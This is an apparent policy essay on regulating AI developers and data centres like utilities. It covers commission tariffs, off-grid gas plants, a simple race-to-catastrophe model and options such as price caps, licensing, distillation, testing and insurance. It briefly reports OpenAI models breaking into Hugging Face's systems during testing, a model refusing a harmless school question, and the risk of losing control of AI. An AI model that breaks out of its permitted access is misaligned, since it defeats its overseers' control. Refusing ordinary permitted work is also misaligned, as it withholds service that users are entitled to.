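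Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) is more critical. It reviews nearly 50 commission proceedings and casts doubt on utilities' assurances that other customers don't pay data centres' costs, partly because many of the contracts are secret. For example, *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) reports that Alabama Power promised its data centre contracts would protect other customers, but blacked out every important term and number in the copies it filed.

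Regulators also compete for investment. Harvard ELI notes that technology companies have repeatedly told commissions they might build elsewhere if rates were unfavourable. In September 2026 the Texas commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A month later a FERC commissioner, David Rosner, called consumer protections "inadequate across the country" (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*). This looks a little like a race to the bottom among states, though Ohio held out against three of the largest technology companies.

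### Indirect regulators of AI

In November 2025 NYU CSMaP's *The Hidden Regulators* argued, drawing on interviews with commissioners and staff in 12 states, that state utility commissions have become AI regulators without anyone planning it. It identifies five powers that commissions have over data centres: making rules, setting rates, granting permits, planning the grid and advising other officials. These powers let commissions influence whether and where companies build data centres, and how they run them. Scott Babwah Brennen, who co-wrote the report, called the commissions "important, if indirect, regulators of AI" in an interview for Pluribus News' *Public utility commissions under microscope as proxy AI regulators*.

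Utility commissions influence data centres only indirectly, by regulating the electricity company. They have no say over which models a data centre trains or how well the developer tests them, so a careless developer gets power on the same terms as a careful one. The NYU researchers still want people who work on AI policy to take part in commission hearings, which are usually open to the public but hard to follow because of poor websites and obscure case names.

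### Leaving the grid

Commissions have less influence over companies that make their own electricity. A large data centre may wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to Pomerantz, while the utility studies whether its lines and plants can handle the load. Rather than wait, Vantage, a data centre company in Virginia, trucked in eight gas turbines and has run its site on them since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Neighbours a few hundred feet away compare the noise to jet engines.

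By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 off-grid gas plants for data centres, with a combined capacity of over 115 gigawatts, more than double California's peak demand. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that 4.9 gigawatts were operating and 15.8 were under construction. Developers may never build much of the rest, but Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (2026) reports that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, and that Anthropic had gone from an insignificant buyer of this power to one of the largest.

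Companies leave the grid mainly to save time. Private plants generally cost more than a grid connection, and an analyst quoted by Newsroom America calls speed the biggest motive. The boom in private plants is therefore poor evidence that strict tariffs drive data centres away, since the long wait for a connection seems to matter much more than the price.

The switch to private plants harms everyone else. The Star's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) reports that efficient gas turbines are scarce, so developers use trailer-mounted generators and engines designed for aircraft and warships, which pollute more. Pomerantz cites an estimate that the private gas plants in development would raise emissions from American electricity by 20 to 33 per cent if companies built them all. Private plants may also be less reliable, because a plant without a grid connection has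 no outside backup when it closes for maintenance.

Other customers also lose a possible contribution to grid costs, because a data centre that was cheap to serve would have lowered the average price.

Pomerantz would offer data centres a faster connection if they pay and operate in ways that benefit all customers. Some tariffs already offer similar incentives, such as quicker connections or smaller minimum payments for companies that supply their own capacity or cut their use when the grid is under strain. He expects utilities to resist his reforms as strongly as data centre companies do, because the reforms would threaten the utilities' profits. The Averch–Johnson effect may be one reason, because a utility has fewer plants to build if a data centre can switch off on the hottest afternoons.

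## Whether utility rules would slow the race or make it safer

Legislators would write utility rules for AI to control prices, access and ownership, but the same rules would change how much developers gain by hurrying. In the simple contest between identical firms, the risk of catastrophe is (V/L) × (n − 1)/n, where V is the prize, L is what a catastrophe costs each firm and n is the number of firms. With a prize of $20 billion and a loss of $100 billion, the main tools would have these effects:

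| What the rule does | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No rule, three developers | 13.3% |
| Price control halves the prize | 6.7% |
| Price control halves the prize, and two more developers enter | 8% |
| Open access brings in two more developers | 16% |
| Separation halves what one of the three developers has to lose | 16% |
| Licensing leaves two developers | 10% |
| An exclusive franchise leaves one | 0% |

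### Shrinking the prize

In this model, a price cap that halved the prize would reduce the risk more than removing one of three developers. It would bring the risk with three developers below 10 per cent, the level with two developers and no cap. Extra developers can raise the risk by half at most, so a rule that cuts the prize by more than a third lowers the risk however many developers it lets in.

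Gan gets a similar result from his more detailed model. When he cuts the prize's share of the laboratories' total potential gain from a half to a quarter, the probability of catastrophe with three laboratories falls from 75 to 49 per cent, slightly below the risk with two laboratories and the original prize. Halving the share requires shrinking the prize itself by two thirds.

Developers care about the profit they expect after winning, so a profit cap could slow them before any of them makes money, if they believed that Congress would keep it. But the cap has to fall mainly on the winner's extra profit (V). Most of what a developer loses in a catastrophe (L) is its own future business, so a cap that halved everyone's profits could halve both V and L, and the risk would stay at 13.3 per cent.

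Cost-based price control could even speed up the race, because a company that earns an allowed return on its capital has a reason to overbuild. A power company that overbuilds ends up with an idle plant, but a model developer could use its surplus chips to train the next model sooner. Suppose that the extra return on faster building offsets a fraction *b* of the loss a developer expects from the added danger. The risk becomes:

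**risk = (V/L) × (n − 1)/n × 1/(1 − b)**

If *b* is a half, overbuilding doubles the risk and cancels the whole benefit of halving the prize. A regulator could leave training chips out of the capital base, so that customers paid only for the chips used to serve their requests. But developers can switch chips between training and serving requests, so the regulator would have to audit how the chips were used continuously.

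Price control also doesn't reduce any part of the prize that doesn't come from customers. Choi and colleagues say one advantage of moving first is that a developer can use its best internal models in its own research. Governments may care more about military power. *Situational Awareness* author Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *Against racing to AGI* quotes and argues against, expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". If three quarters of the prize came from advantages like these, halving the part that comes from customers would lower the risk only from 13.3 to 11.7 per cent.

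### Shortening the lead

Portability and interoperability rules reduce the number of customers a first mover can keep. In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to test a product, the first mover kept 70 per cent of the market, and both firms skipped the test. If easier switching cut that share below about 61 per cent, a firm would no longer gain by launching early while its rival tested. Between 56 and 61 per cent, each firm would still launch early if it expected the other to. Below 56 per cent, both would test.

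Gan's model supports the same conclusion. In it, halving the effect of a head start on a laboratory's odds of winning lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Easier switching is probably the most promising utility tool for someone who fears the race, because it doesn't reward overbuilding or require officials to set prices. But it has a drawback for safety, since customers could also leave more easily when a careful model refused their requests.

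### Adding and removing racers

Equal-treatment rules at the model layer mostly protect application companies such as Windsurf, which don't need to build the most capable model. At the cloud layer, they would help new model developers get scarce chips, which would add competitors to the race.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make AGI safer only while the number of developers stays below the point at which racing has a negative expected value. Open access to computing power could therefore help at first but become harmful as more developers entered. In a version of Gan's model where each new laboratory adds its own danger, each laboratory may race less hard as the field grows, but total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one laboratory to five. Total risk could instead fall as the field grows if only the fastest developer's speed matters, as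 in Polborn's earlier model.

Structural separation would speed up the race in some ways and slow it in others. If Google sold off Gemini, the new company would have less to lose than Google does. If one of three developers stood to lose $50 billion instead of $100 billion, the risk would rise to 16 per cent, as much as if two more competitors had entered, and that developer would win 60 per cent of the time. An independent cloud company would also be more willing to rent to newcomers. But separation would shrink the prize, because the winner could no longer use its model to take over neighbouring markets. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so separation is hard to recommend as a way to slow the race.

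Licensing reduces the number of developers in the race. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek set out the case for having very few. The argument is that a responsible monopolist would give society time to understand and regulate AI, and that officials can monitor a few developers more easily than many.

The zero risk in the table is too low, because a real monopolist would still want revenue sooner and ignore most of the harm to the public. Awarding the franchise could also start a worse race. If Congress promised it to whoever had the best model in 2028, the prize would be the whole market. With three developers, doubling the prize would raise the risk to 26.7 per cent until the award. Choosing the winner by its safety record would avoid this, but one company would still control a technology that businesses and government agencies depend on. That company would also know far more about its models than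 the officials regulating it.

### Dangerous customers

A duty to serve could oblige a developer to supply people who want to cause harm. Older duties to serve had some exceptions. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes the company that Samuel Morse set up in 1846 to sell telegraph service. Its bylaws promised that the "first to come shall be first served", except that government messages could go first in great public emergencies. AI would need broader exceptions, because a model developer has to judge what an answer would let the customer do, while a telegraph company could carry almost any message without danger.

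Those judgements annoy people who mean no harm. The Wire's *Who Gets the Good AI Model* describes complaints that a model refused a school question about mitochondria and that the good version is reserved for partners with clearance. A developer could also use safety as a pretext for refusing a competitor.

Ramzanali and Rajan would ban only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination, so Congress could settle much of this conflict by defining what is reasonable. A developer might have to publish the safety rule behind a refusal and apply it equally to its own products and partners. The developer could then give hospitals a dangerous new model a month early so they could repair their systems, but it would have to include hospitals that bought their software from a rival. Anthropic would have failed this test when it cut off Windsurf, because it gave no safety reason.

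A start-up that is wrongly refused access can receive damages later, but nobody can undo an attack that a model made possible. This is a good reason to let developers refuse first and defend the decision afterwards, and to make them pay heavy damages if safety was only an excuse.

An approved list of customers would spare developers some of these decisions. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes a bill that applies this idea to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. The bill would guarantee agents secure access to certain large online platforms, and the FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents and restrict any that abused that trust. A similar registry could cover companies that want access to a model's most dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software.

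The draft neutrality law also treats a developer's own units as customers. If the research department counted as a customer, a developer that used an unreleased model to write code would have to offer that model to outsiders too. This would shrink the developer's lead, but a dangerous model might reach the market before anyone had finished testing it. Congress could exempt internal research, although this would protect one of the leading developer's main advantages.

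### Copying a model through its outputs

A customer can copy many of a model's abilities without seeing its weights by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The blogger vrypan argued in July 2026 that utility law should protect distillation. Telephone companies could charge for calls but could not decide which lawful services people built on the network, and vrypan thinks people who pay for a model's answers should be equally free to use them. Vrypan accepts that prices would probably rise at first, because a developer that sold below cost would be subsidising its future competitors.

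The draft neutrality law has no clause on copying. A ban on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers, would probably survive if it covered every customer, since it would treat them all alike. But developers also distill their own large models into small ones, and a rival could demand the same right. The draft's exception for deceptive activity would help a developer against a rival that used thousands of fake accounts, but not against one that asked openly.

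Protecting distillation would make a lead less valuable and bring more developers into the race. If it halved the prize and doubled the number of developers from three to six, the risk in the simple contest would fall to 8.3 per cent. That estimate leaves out misuse, the main objection to protecting distillation. A copied model might not refuse requests that the original refused, and its owner may be in a country where American law doesn't apply. Congress could protect distillation of ordinary models and let developers forbid it for models that outside testers rate as dangerous.

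### Direct safety rules

Several governments have chosen to regulate safety without controlling prices or access. Their laws, and some of the proposals before Congress, differ in whether they slow anyone down:

| Rule | Main requirement | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No limit |
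| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No limit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | No limit |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general models | Regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Senator Warner's testing bill | Let the National Security Agency lead tests of leading models before release | Delays releases |
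| Common rule on research | Keep every developer's capability research below a limit | Direct limit |

The three state laws should make it harder for a company to abandon its safety promises quietly. But like the White House accord, they do little about the incentive to abandon them, since a developer still gains by getting ahead.

Developers might also offset part of any improvement in safety by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model. There, making safety research a quarter more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept the same pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent.

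Compulsory testing before release applies to every developer, so none loses customers by complying. Choi and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as an example of the direct regulation that may be needed to prevent premature releases. The summary of Warner's bill says the tests would determine a model's risk, but it doesn't mention a power to block a release. Without that power, a developer could still release a model that failed the tests.

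Even a strict test before release would not restrain the race in internal development. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own testing, before any release decision. A developer can also use an untested model to build its successor. Only a rule that covers internal use, such as a limit on capability research, would slow that work. Such a limit needs close monitoring because, as Gan notes, a laboratory that secretly sped up would improve its odds of winning. He also thinks antitrust law should distinguish agreements on research pace and safety from agreements on prices.

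Congress can adopt both safety rules and utility rules. In his testimony, Ramzanali proposed a neutrality rule along with compulsory government testing of models before release. The tests would also cover downloadable models, but he doesn't want them to amount to a ban on such models. Combining the two rules is better than adopting either alone, because the neutrality rule protects start-ups and the testing protects people who never bought the product.

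### Liability and insurance

If liability made each of the three developers in the simple contest count $1 trillion of harm instead of its own $100 billion loss, the risk would fall to 1.3 per cent. But a developer can't pay more than it is worth, which is the main reason to add compulsory insurance. If careless testing raised the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 to 2 per cent, it would add $500 million to the expected yearly harm, but only $100 million to the expected loss of a developer worth $10 billion. If the law required that developer to insure the full $50 billion, an insurer that noticed the carelessness could add the whole $500 million to the premium.

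*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer offsets this by inspecting the company, charging more for greater risk or refusing cover. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win market share, much as garages and rating agencies competed by being lenient.

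To curb a race to the bottom, Trout therefore prefers a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. One specialised insurer would have a monopoly on covering the few leading developers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned jointly by its customers. Each developer would then help to pay for its rivals' accidents and would have a reason to make those rivals more careful. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone.

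Insurance slows developers only if a hasty release costs more to insure or the insurer refuses to cover it. Insurers would struggle to set the right premium for a disaster that has never happened. No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so insurance suits accidents that are very large but survivable.

### Developers abroad

American rules might slow American developers and let foreign ones overtake them. Suppose, in the simple contest, that three American developers compete with one foreign developer, and that American price control halves the prize for the Americans only. The risk of catastrophe falls from 15 to 8.6 per cent, but the foreign developer speeds up by almost a third, and its chance of winning rises from 25 to 57 per cent.

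At least in this model, then, national rules can still help in a global race, despite the common objection that they are useless. The more serious objection is that the United States might not accept the result. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that regulation can sometimes restrain a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do across national borders. A model by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

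A country can still set conditions for foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU does for American developers. That gives it some influence over the profits developers compete for, but little over models that people have already downloaded or that a foreign army uses. Controlling chips and cloud computing gives it more influence, because developers need both before they have anything to sell. A neutrality law for the cloud would therefore need the same exception for foreign adversaries as the draft law for models.

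### The Congress of 2027

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and most of their announced plans for AI are not utility rules. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, lists bills on independent testing, liability and the electricity costs of data centres. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, plans to pursue the testing and liability bills. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, has made electricity costs a priority. The priorities in the report do not include a neutrality rule for models or a break-up of AI companies.

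A new utility rule would most likely cover electricity. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that in June a House subcommittee passed, by voice vote, a bipartisan bill to make data centres and other very large customers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a measure on consumers' electricity costs "relatively toothless" and described it as the only AI legislation that could plausibly pass before the elections. Bills that don't pass before the Congress ends, including Warner's and Bernie Sanders's, have to start again in the next one.

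President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. They could also attach AI rules to a bill Congress must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

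Public opinion gives both parties a reason to act. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) cite an October survey in which 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. They criticise the Democrats for still having no compelling plan. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the party was divided in June between seeking a compromise with Republicans and pursuing sweeping regulation.

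A compromise would probably have to settle what happens to state laws. In March the president's advisers pressed Congress for a national standard that would override many state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules* (2026). The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that the administration's framework would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for other people's crimes. Some Republicans also want federal requirements for developers. A bill from Republican Senator Blackburn's office combines federal pre-emption with an evaluation programme for advanced AI, liability for developers and a register of foreign developers. Democrats might accept some pre-emption in return for compulsory testing. Whether this made AI safer would depend on whether the federal test was stricter than the state laws it replaced.

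Pre-emption could also block the easiest route to a neutrality law, which is through state legislatures. Ramzanali and Wheeler pointed out that states could pass one without waiting for Congress, as California did for internet access. They had less hope of an early example from Europe, where the European Commission had decided not to extend its ban on self-preferencing by large platforms to generative AI.
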